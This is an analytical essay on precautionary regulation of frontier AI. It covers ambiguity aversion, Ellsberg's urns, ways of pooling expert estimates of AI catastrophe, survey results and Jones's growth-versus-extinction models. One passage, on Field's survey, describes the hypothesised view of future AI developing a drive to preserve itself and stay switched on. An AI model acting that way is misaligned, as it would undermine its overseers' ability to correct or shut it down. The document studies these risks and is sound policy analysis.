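# Ambiguity aversion and worst-case rules in precautionary AI regulation

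## The regulator's choice: risk, ambiguity and severe harm

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. Governments have applied it to chemicals, food additives and genetically modified crops, and it is now part of the debate about frontier AI, the most capable AI systems that developers can build at a given time. In the simplest case, the regulator either permits or restricts a development, such as training a larger model or releasing it to the public. Permitting it means accepting some chance of a catastrophe along with the benefits, while restricting it reduces the danger but gives up benefits.

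A regulator might lean towards restriction out of severe-harm aversion, the view that a catastrophe would be so bad that it deserves more weight than the money or lives lost would give it alone. A regulator might also do so out of ambiguity aversion, which is wariness of unknown probabilities. Nobody knows the probability of the catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by factors of ten or more. Acting on the most pessimistic credible estimate is one example of ambiguity aversion. Severe-harm aversion has fairly uncontroversial foundations, but adding ambiguity aversion as a further reason for caution is more controversial.

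### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The usual view is that people's choices reveal this number, even for an event that can happen only once. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg traced this idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who described a credence of 1/3 as the kind of belief that would lead someone to bet at odds of 2 to 1. After Ramsey, the statistician L. J. Savage turned the idea into axioms. If a person's choices among bets obey these axioms, an observer can work out the person's credences from those choices alone.

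The standard theory of rational choice combines credences with utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each possible outcome is. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes cost-benefit analysis as a working version of this rule, in which analysts assign monetary values to lives and landscapes according to what people would pay to keep them or accept for losing them.

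Aversion to severe harm is compatible with expected utility theory. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) thinks a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. The expected number of deaths is one. A government that knows this probability and would pay more to remove the risk than to prevent one certain death is giving the catastrophe extra weight. This need not violate any of the theory's axioms, because the extra weight goes into the utilities and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

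### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urns

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty. Usage has shifted since then. Here "risk" means uncertainty in which people know or agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, as with dice or a large insurance pool. "Ambiguity" means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, because evidence is thin or experts disagree. Many writers call this Knightian or deep uncertainty. Neither term covers the harder case in which the decision maker cannot even list the possible outcomes, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ignorance.

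Regulators often face ambiguity and do not always handle it well. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, argues that agencies using a method built on quantified risk are tempted to ignore whatever they cannot quantify. His example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because, it said, the risk could not be quantified. This amounts to treating an unknown probability as zero, which critics and supporters of ambiguity aversion can equally reject. They disagree about what a regulator should do after seriously trying to quantify the risk.

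Ellsberg's two urns are the standard illustration. Urn I contains 100 balls, each red or black, but the bettor does not know how many are red; the number could be anything from 0 to 100. Urn II contains exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn from the chosen urn, and nothing otherwise. Ellsberg found that people typically do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and likewise for black.

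No credence makes both preferences consistent with maximising expected utility. Let q be the bettor's credence that a ball from Urn I is red, so that 1 − q is the credence that it is black. Each colour has probability 1/2 in Urn II. Preferring Urn II for the bet on red therefore implies that q is less than 1/2, while preferring it for the bet on black implies that 1 − q is less than 1/2, and so that q is more than 1/2. The bettor is not simply avoiding the worst outcome either, since a losing bet pays nothing from either urn. The bettor's preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, beyond anything that expected utility would recommend, is called ambiguity aversion.

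Ellsberg admitted that he had gathered his answers informally, largely from fellow theorists, but he could point to an almost identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. He was more impressed that people stood by their choices after seeing the contradiction. Some of his subjects, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa violated them and felt guilty. Savage, who had formulated the axioms, violated them and still wanted to do so when Ellsberg last tested him. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which violates the axioms just as much. Knight had once considered a similar pair of urns and concluded that a man who did not know the proportions would have to act as if the chances were equal.

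This evidence shows that ambiguity aversion is common among thoughtful people, but not yet that a public body should share it. The bettor gives up no expected winnings by choosing Urn II, because the symmetry between the colours makes the two urns look equally good on average. A regulator who avoids ambiguity by restricting AI, however, gives up some of AI's benefits. Ellsberg's subjects would apparently have given something up too. Even after seeing a small sample from Urn I, such as one red ball and one black, they put a clearly lower price on a draw from it than on a draw from Urn II.

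On Ellsberg's account of ambiguity, a forecast about AI resembles an urn more closely than it seems to. He thought ambiguity depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on whether it all points the same way, so there can be a great deal of ambiguity despite plenty of evidence if the evidence or opinions conflict. He expected people to find the results of research and development ambiguous, among other cases. He also insisted that the estimate of an event's probability should already reflect all the evidence about how likely it is. Ambiguity concerns how much confidence that finished estimate deserves. A regulator who raises the estimate itself because of new evidence is therefore updating, not showing ambiguity aversion.

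### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties refer to the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", and rarely to credences or urns. The principle has many versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, contains a weak one, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

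Sunstein sees a continuum between such versions and describes four points on it, taken from the lawyer Richard Stewart. The weakest version holds only that uncertainty does not rule out regulation. The next adds a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found harm. The last two apply when an activity might do substantial harm and its supporters cannot show that it presents no appreciable risk. The third version then requires the best available technology, and the strictest prohibits the activity. For a frontier model, the weakest version would let a regulator act before the science is settled, while the strictest would stop the developer from training the model without first making a case for its safety.

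Sunstein accepts the weak versions as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand proof before any action. He objects to the strong versions because restrictions create dangers of their own. A principle that forbids every possibly dangerous step therefore forbids both the activity and its restriction, and leads, in his words, "in no direction at all". Sachs (2011) replies that strong precaution can give practical guidance. His example is the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which he considers underprotective and which the strong principle could help to repair. The reply has some force, since a rule about who must prove what does change how an agency works. But as Sunstein observes of Wingspread, everything then depends on what the party with the burden of proof has to show.

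Sorting versions of the precautionary principle into weak and strong does not settle that question, and the distinction itself may be unclear. In *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management*, Ahteensuu (2022) argues from the debate over biotechnology that the distinction is ambiguous and therefore of little use.

None of the versions specifies a decision rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and officials can add iron acetate to it or leave it alone. According to one scientific opinion the treatment will save the lake, according to another the lake will recover anyway, and according to a third it will die regardless. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the treatment's side effects on animals that drink the water count as −5. Maximin, which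 picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours leaving the lake alone, because treatment could result in both a dead lake and harmed animals (−17), while the worst outcome without treatment is a dead lake (−12). Minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest, favours treatment, because its largest shortfall is 5, compared with 7 for leaving the lake alone. Hansson defends maximin as the proper reading of precaution and other writers defend minimax regret, so they would disagree about whether to treat the lake even though they accept precaution and the same numbers.

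The precautionary principle is no more definite when applied to AI. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-education project at the University of Texas, asked whether the principle could help people judge those who press on with AI development. It concluded that it probably could not, because the principle doesn't make it any more certain how dangers weigh against benefits. That is a fair criticism of the principle as a slogan. To work out what a cautious regulator should do, one has to write down the costs, harms and probabilities and see which of them determines the decision.

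### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to train and release a new frontier system. The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates about real AI. Restricting the system removes the danger completely but forgoes 20 units of benefit for certain. Permitting it causes no loss unless it leads to a catastrophe, in which case the loss is 1,000 units. Three equally well-qualified advisers have looked at the evidence and put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%.

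Write c for the cost of restriction, L for the harm of the catastrophe and p for its probability. To allow for severe-harm aversion, add a severity weight k, the factor by which the regulator multiplies the harm. At k = 1 the regulator takes the harm at its face value of 1,000 units. At k = 3 the same catastrophe counts as 3,000. The expected loss from permitting is p × k × L, and the loss from restricting is c, whatever p may be. Restriction is the better option when

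p × k × L > c, that is, when p > c/(kL).

The right-hand side, p* = c/(kL), is the probability threshold above which restriction is worth its cost. With c = 20 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 2% at k = 1. Tripling the weight on the harm, to k = 3, cuts it to about 0.67%.

At k = 1, all three advisers' credences are below the 2% threshold, and the highest is only half of it, so the regulator can permit the system without deciding whom to believe. At k = 3, the threshold falls between the middle credence and the highest, so the decision depends on how she uses the three credences. She could take their average, (0.1 + 0.3 + 1)/3, or about 0.47%. This is a pooled credence, a single probability formed from several people's. Or she could act on the highest credence because she cannot rule it out. The expected losses from permitting the system, to compare with the 20-unit loss from restricting it,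 are as follows:

| Credence the regulator acts on | Expected loss at k = 1 | Expected loss at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 0.47% | 4.7: permit | 14: permit |
| Highest, 1% | 10: permit | 30: restrict |

The regulator restricts the system in only one of the four cells, where she both gives the catastrophe triple weight and listens only to her most pessimistic adviser. She lets it go ahead if she triples the weight but averages her advisers, or if she listens only to the most pessimistic one but gives the harm no extra weight.

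This happens because the two layers multiply. The expected loss starts at 4.7 units and has to grow by a factor of about 4.3 before restriction is the better choice. The severity weight multiplies it by 3, and moving from the average credence to the highest multiplies it by a little over 2. Neither is enough alone, but together they multiply it by about 6.4, well above the 4.3 needed. A regulator who kept the average credence and raised her severity weight from 3 to 6.4 would reach the same 30 units, but she would probably feel obliged to explain why a catastrophe should count for more than six times its size. Acting on the highest credence has the same effect on the result and can look like mere prudence about the evidence.

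Restricting the system may be prudent. The adviser with the highest estimate may be right, and averaging is only one way to combine three opinions. But this regulator has already given the severity of the harm the weight she thinks it deserves, and on that basis she would permit the system. Does her advisers' disagreement give her a good reason to restrict it anyway?

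## Expert disagreement about AI catastrophe and how to combine it

The three invented advisers differ by a factor of ten. Real experts differ by much more, but partly because they answered different questions and hold different values, and neither makes a probability unknown. The regulator needs to know how much disagreement remains after accounting for these differences. She also has to combine several estimates into one, and her method can determine the decision before she applies any ambiguity aversion.

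### How far the estimates differ

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with special skill and training in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2023, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives the spread of estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, with a quarter of them at 0.25% or below and a quarter at 12% or above. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them put the risk at 1% or less.

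The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people, asking AI researchers how likely they think it is that further progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a comparably severe and permanent way. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. The median answer had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave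 at least 25%.

A much smaller Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, from October 2026, supports the same conclusion. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of them see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

Individual estimates vary even more. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while also saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction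 to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. At the extremes, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, at effectively zero.

### What the experts disagree about

These people did not all answer the same question. Someone could consistently put 1% on extinction within ten years and 10% on extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time in the future. The definition of "catastrophe" also varies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a loss of over $100 billion was enough to count. When the Forecasting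 Research Institute questioned experts again in late spring 2026, it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. AI Impacts says in its methodology *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability its respondents gave is for literal extinction and how much is for outcomes they consider similarly bad.

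A regulator can clear up much of this by specifying the question. In the invented example, the probability refers to a specific event, the loss of 1,000 units, and the decision concerns one system. The surveys ask about all future AI and don't specify what precautions respondents should assume. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay objected that policy needs an estimate of how much difference an intervention would make, which a general probability of doom doesn't provide. So the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey can't simply replace an adviser's 1%, even if it is correct.

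The form of the question also affects the answers. Karger and colleagues gave some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given under the usual prompt. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its survey, because nobody else seems to have repeated the result, and because a respondent who meant one in a million but wanted a whole percentage would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. It also notes that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. These are reasonable answers, but a shift of that size should make anyone cautious about reading much into the difference between 0.1% and 0.3%.

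Disagreement about values is a separate issue. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, Portfolio reports. Two researchers may agree on the probability of catastrophe but answer differently because one cares more about the lost benefits or less about the catastrophe. In the regulator's formula, such differences belong in the cost of restriction c, the harm L or the severity weight k. They don't change p or create ambiguity, though they may make the politics harder.

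The remaining disagreement is about the evidence and the models people use to interpret it. If the advisers have seen different evidence, the regulator does not know what the combined evidence would support, which is a form of ambiguity. She can reduce it by making them share what they know. If they have read the same papers and still expect AI to behave in quite different ways, sharing won't help, and the ambiguity will last until better evidence is available.

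Field's survey suggests that both kinds are present. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. The answers clustered around two views, one of AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other of future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

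Many respondents also didn't know the arguments for worrying. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises.

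This inference is weak. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Field also had respondents read a short text, in some cases a vivid warning about AI, and their views barely changed. Reading one passage is a weak test, but few people in the forecasting tournament changed their views either, after months of trying to persuade each other. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Much of the spread therefore looks like disagreement between models, which leaves a regulator with ambiguity even after she has asked all the obvious questions.

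### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They argue that a legitimate state owes people a reason they could accept when it limits their freedom, so a probability used to justify a restriction must itself be justified. They know of only three ways to do this: extrapolating from past cases, deducing the number from a theory, or trusting a forecaster's judgement.

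Insurers can estimate a driver's risk well from past cases because they have records of many similar drivers. Extinction through AI has no such record. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For asteroids, scientists can use theory to work out how often a large impact should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

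Kapoor and Narayanan argue that forecasters' track records cannot show whose judgement to trust about rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that she is less accurate would take roughly 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of scoring predictions.

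Kapoor and Narayanan also expect estimates of extinction risk from AI to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens, which encourages anyone who is unsure to give a higher estimate. Averaging the forecasts does not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, and should choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible.

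They are probably right about past cases and theory, but the argument from track records is less damaging than it looks, at least for a regulator with a threshold of 2%. They calculate that the number of forecasts needed under the logarithmic rule is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster will give. A forecaster who never went below 10% would be detected after roughly ten thousand forecasts, compared with a hundred million for one who never went below 1%. Track records might therefore reveal the kind of exaggeration that would mislead this regulator most, although skill in predicting elections, for example, might still not carry over to AI.

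The complaint about scoring is weaker. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in a note that a forecaster with a range of estimates in mind scores best by reporting the mean, which may be higher than the median. But a regulator who multiplies probability by loss needs the mean.

The step from unreliable numbers to a policy of not restricting AI is the hardest to accept. Permitting a system is also a bet on a probability, which in the invented example is a bet that the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. AI Impacts similarly replies that policy decisions are always bets on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever decides. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. The Wingspread statement puts the burden on the other side. Either rule needs a defence,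 and the unreliability of the forecasts cannot provide one, because it makes proof equally hard for both sides.

Rough estimates can also be precise enough for the decision. With the advisers' original credences, the regulator could permit the system at k = 1 without deciding whom to believe. Imprecision is a problem only when the range of estimates includes the threshold, as it did at k = 3. In that case, Kapoor and Narayanan have a point, though the legal scholar Matthew Tokson sees such uncertainty as a reason to use maximin rather than leave AI unrestricted.

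### Harms that nobody has imagined

An adviser who gives a probability of catastrophe has some catastrophe in mind. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more concerned about catastrophes that nobody has imagined. They sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. An analyst who works only from history will miss the last two kinds, and may assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, a term they take from the writer Nassim Taleb.

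Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy adapted from terrorism insurance. A US federal programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. One scenario, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and where someone might have stopped it. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks professionally, would estimate how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much damage it would do, then revise those figures as they follow real events. The agency would combine the results into an updated estimate of the risk, publish it with the story, and start on another story.

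The calculation is the same as in ordinary insurance. Catastrophes of a given type occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If size and timing are independent, the expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss, much like the regulator's p × L. She can add these products across scenarios if the scenarios do not overlap. Her sum leaves out any catastrophe that nobody has described, so a list based on history alone gives too low a total.

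In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) urges the US government to run this exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would be useful because it can turn ignorance into ambiguity, giving a danger that nobody had thought of a description and a disputed probability. It would not produce the track record that Kapoor and Narayanan find missing, because an underwriter who prices something unprecedented is still using judgement.

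Making people put figures on specific stories need not raise the total. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to restrain excessive pessimism as well. Whether it does depends on the underwriters, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. The agency will also have to guess at what it has left out, however many rounds it runs.

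### Combining the estimates

Now suppose the advisers disagreed more and gave 0.1%, 1% and 10%, which is closer to the spread among the tournament's AI experts. The regulator could take the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean), as before, which gives 3.7%. Or she could take the geometric mean, the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, which gives 1%. (Statisticians often apply the geometric mean to odds instead of probabilities, but here that makes almost no difference.) The loss from restriction is still 20 units.

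| Pooling rule | Pooled credence | Expected loss at k = 1 | Expected loss at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7% | 37: restrict | 111: restrict |
| Geometric mean | 1% | 10: permit | 30: restrict |

At k = 1 the threshold is 2%, so the pooling rule alone determines whether the regulator restricts the system. She has added no weight for severity and shown no aversion to ambiguity. With the original credences of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, she would permit the system under either rule, even at k = 3, because their geometric mean is about 0.31% and their arithmetic mean is 0.47%.

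The arithmetic mean is higher because the most worried adviser contributes 10 of the 11.1 percentage points in the sum, or 90%. Without her estimate, the mean would drop to 0.55%, and the regulator would permit the system. If the least worried adviser's estimate were excluded instead, the mean would rise to about 5.5%. If he cut his estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 3.70% to 3.67%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.1%. If any adviser said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others thought.

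There is a good argument for giving the worried adviser so much weight. Suppose the regulator thinks each adviser is equally likely to have the right probability. At k = 1, the expected loss from permitting is 1 unit if the first adviser is right, 10 if the second is and 100 if the third is. The average is 37, the same figure that the arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives. This is an expected-utility calculation, and it already weights the chance that the worried adviser is right by the loss expected in that case. If the regulator later also leans towards the highest estimate, it counts the same pessimism twice.

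One advantage of the geometric mean is that the regulator gets the same result whether she pools the advisers' odds before or after they update on new evidence, provided the evidence multiplies every adviser's odds by the same factor. The geometric mean of the odds then changes by that factor too. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters unless she also shifts weight towards the advisers whom the evidence surprised less.

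Which rule is better depends on why the advisers disagree. If they hold rival models of AI and one of the models is roughly right, the arithmetic mean is the better choice. If they are making noisy guesses from the same evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is better because it lets those errors cancel. The signs that experts disagree about models favour the arithmetic mean, but the effect of asking for estimates as "1 in X" suggests that their answers are also quite noisy.

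Published surveys involve the same choice of how to combine answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%, because a minority gave very high figures. The survey's questions about when AI will reach various milestones need more processing. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a probability distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and that both steps require judgement.

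Both means also leave out how the advisers formed their views. Suppose two advisers started at 1% and each saw evidence that raised their credence to 10%. If they saw the same evidence, 10% is a fair summary. If they saw independent evidence, someone who had both pieces would multiply the original odds by 11 twice and arrive at 55%. Averaging gives 10% in either case. Agreement among experts is therefore strong evidence only if they reached it independently.

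*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes an extreme case of overlapping opinions. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers centred on 10%, but Kauk warns that they probably echo the training data, including published polls of experts. A regulator who treated the models as 241 additional experts would mostly be counting those polls again. Human experts' opinions also overlap, because they read the same polls and one another's papers, but nobody knows by how much.

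The choice of respondents can matter just as much. Before the talks at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, along with changes to the question and the passage of two years. Irving's estimate comes from interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

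AI Impacts has taken more care, leaving any mention of risk out of its survey invitations. In 2023, respondents who had thought little about the social impact of advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Together, these facts are good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but the whole field could still share a bias. The survey also probably missed many researchers at the frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on.

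The regulator would face the same problem on a small scale if she added three close colleagues of her most worried adviser to the panel. Her original advisers had given 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and each newcomer also said 10%. The arithmetic mean would rise from 3.7% to about 6.9%. The geometric mean would rise from 1% to about 3.2%, so both rules would now favour restriction at k = 1, even if the newcomers had brought no evidence of their own.

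## How much caution severe harm justifies on its own

A regulator who fully trusts a single probability of catastrophe faces no ambiguity, but she may still want to restrict a system that will probably do no harm. First, the loss may be so large that even a small chance of it outweighs the benefits. Second, each further unit lost may hurt more than the one before, because people have less left. Third, she may believe that a sensible decision gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The severity weight of 3 in the running example could come from the second reason, the third, or both, but the first requires no severity weight.

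### The size of the loss

With no severity weight (k = 1), the regulator's threshold is c/L, or 2%. If the loss were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.2%. The advisers' average credence of 0.47% would exceed it, so she would restrict without any special attitude to catastrophe.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, turns this into a safety rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He is responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as a distraction from present harms. Price thinks people who want to set the danger aside bear the heavier burden of proof, because a mistake on their side would do much more harm.

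Price takes a rough ceiling on acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He suggests that AI that threatens the whole species should be at least that safe. But this comparison leaves out the cost of safety. With c = 20, a threshold of one in 10 million would imply a loss of 200 million units. Price's rule is more convincing about which dangers deserve attention. A test that cost 0.1 units and caught every dangerous system would be worth running at any probability above 0.01%. Restriction costs 200 times as much, so it is justified only above 2%.

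### Diminishing marginal utility

An extra unit of wealth usually matters less to someone who already has a lot. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and they often describe its strength with a single number, γ (gamma). At γ = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, doubling a person's wealth halves the value of one more unit. At γ = 2 the value falls to a quarter, and at γ = 3 to an eighth.

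If society starts with wealth W and u is its utility function, the threshold becomes

p* = [u(W) − u(W − c)] / [u(W) − u(W − L)].

This threshold is the utility lost through restriction divided by the utility lost in the catastrophe. Suppose, for this calculation only, that W is 1,500 units, so that the catastrophe destroys two thirds of it. The severity weight k is then the number that makes the simpler formula, c/(kL), give the same threshold.

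| Curvature | Implied severity weight | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 1 | 2% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 1.6 | 1.2% |
| γ = 2 | 3.0 | 0.68% |
| γ = 3 | 5.9 | 0.34% |

So a curvature of 2 is enough to produce the severity weight in the running example. With a curvature of 3, the threshold falls below the advisers' average credence, and the regulator restricts the system on severity alone. But the weight also depends on how much wealth remains after the catastrophe. If society had 10,000 units of wealth, the same loss would take only a tenth of it, and a curvature of 2 would give a severity weight of about 1.1.

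### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Curvature also reduces the value of what AI might add. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) models the trade-off between growth and existential risk. He supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a small chance each year, δ, of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it.

To compare AI's gains in consumption with its risk to life, Jones needs the value of a year of life. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year of a 40-year-old's life. That is about six times average consumption, which he puts at $40,000. This ratio is v. One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a probability δ of losing lives worth v times consumption, so society should continue as long as δ × v is no more than 10%. As people get richer, v rises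 because their lives become more valuable to them and extra consumption becomes less valuable, so society should eventually stop.

With δ at 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance. If δ is 2%, the stopping point is v = 5, which society has already passed, so it should never start under any of these utility functions. Jones made up both values of δ, but they show how much can depend on a small difference in the estimate.

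A second version of the model has a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. With AI, everyone either dies at once or enjoys faster growth and perhaps a life expectancy of 200. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk that society should accept.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption at once |
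|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The last column shows why curvature matters so much. When γ is above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit, so even infinite riches are only a modest improvement on what people have now. Under exactly logarithmic utility there is no limit, and society should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite riches. Jones finds this unappealing, and most readers will probably agree.

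Unlike extra consumption, longer lives don't lose their value as people get richer, and Jones describes them as being in the same units as the risk of extinction. With less discounting of the future, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but rises to 91% if they double. Someone who cares greatly about future generations could therefore be either very cautious or very bold, depending on how much AI improves medicine. Before the regulator reduces the value of her 20 units of lost benefit to account for the curvature of utility, she needs to know whether they are consumer goods or medical cures.

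The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, almost exactly the cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 2. The match is a coincidence, since the survey didn't ask about Jones's gamble, but the comparison shows that ordinary assumptions about utility can make expected risks of this size unacceptable.

In later work, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same $10 million value of life, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The baseline is a 1% extinction risk over ten years, half of which spending could remove. If spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year.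 This figure counts only people alive today. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum at 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

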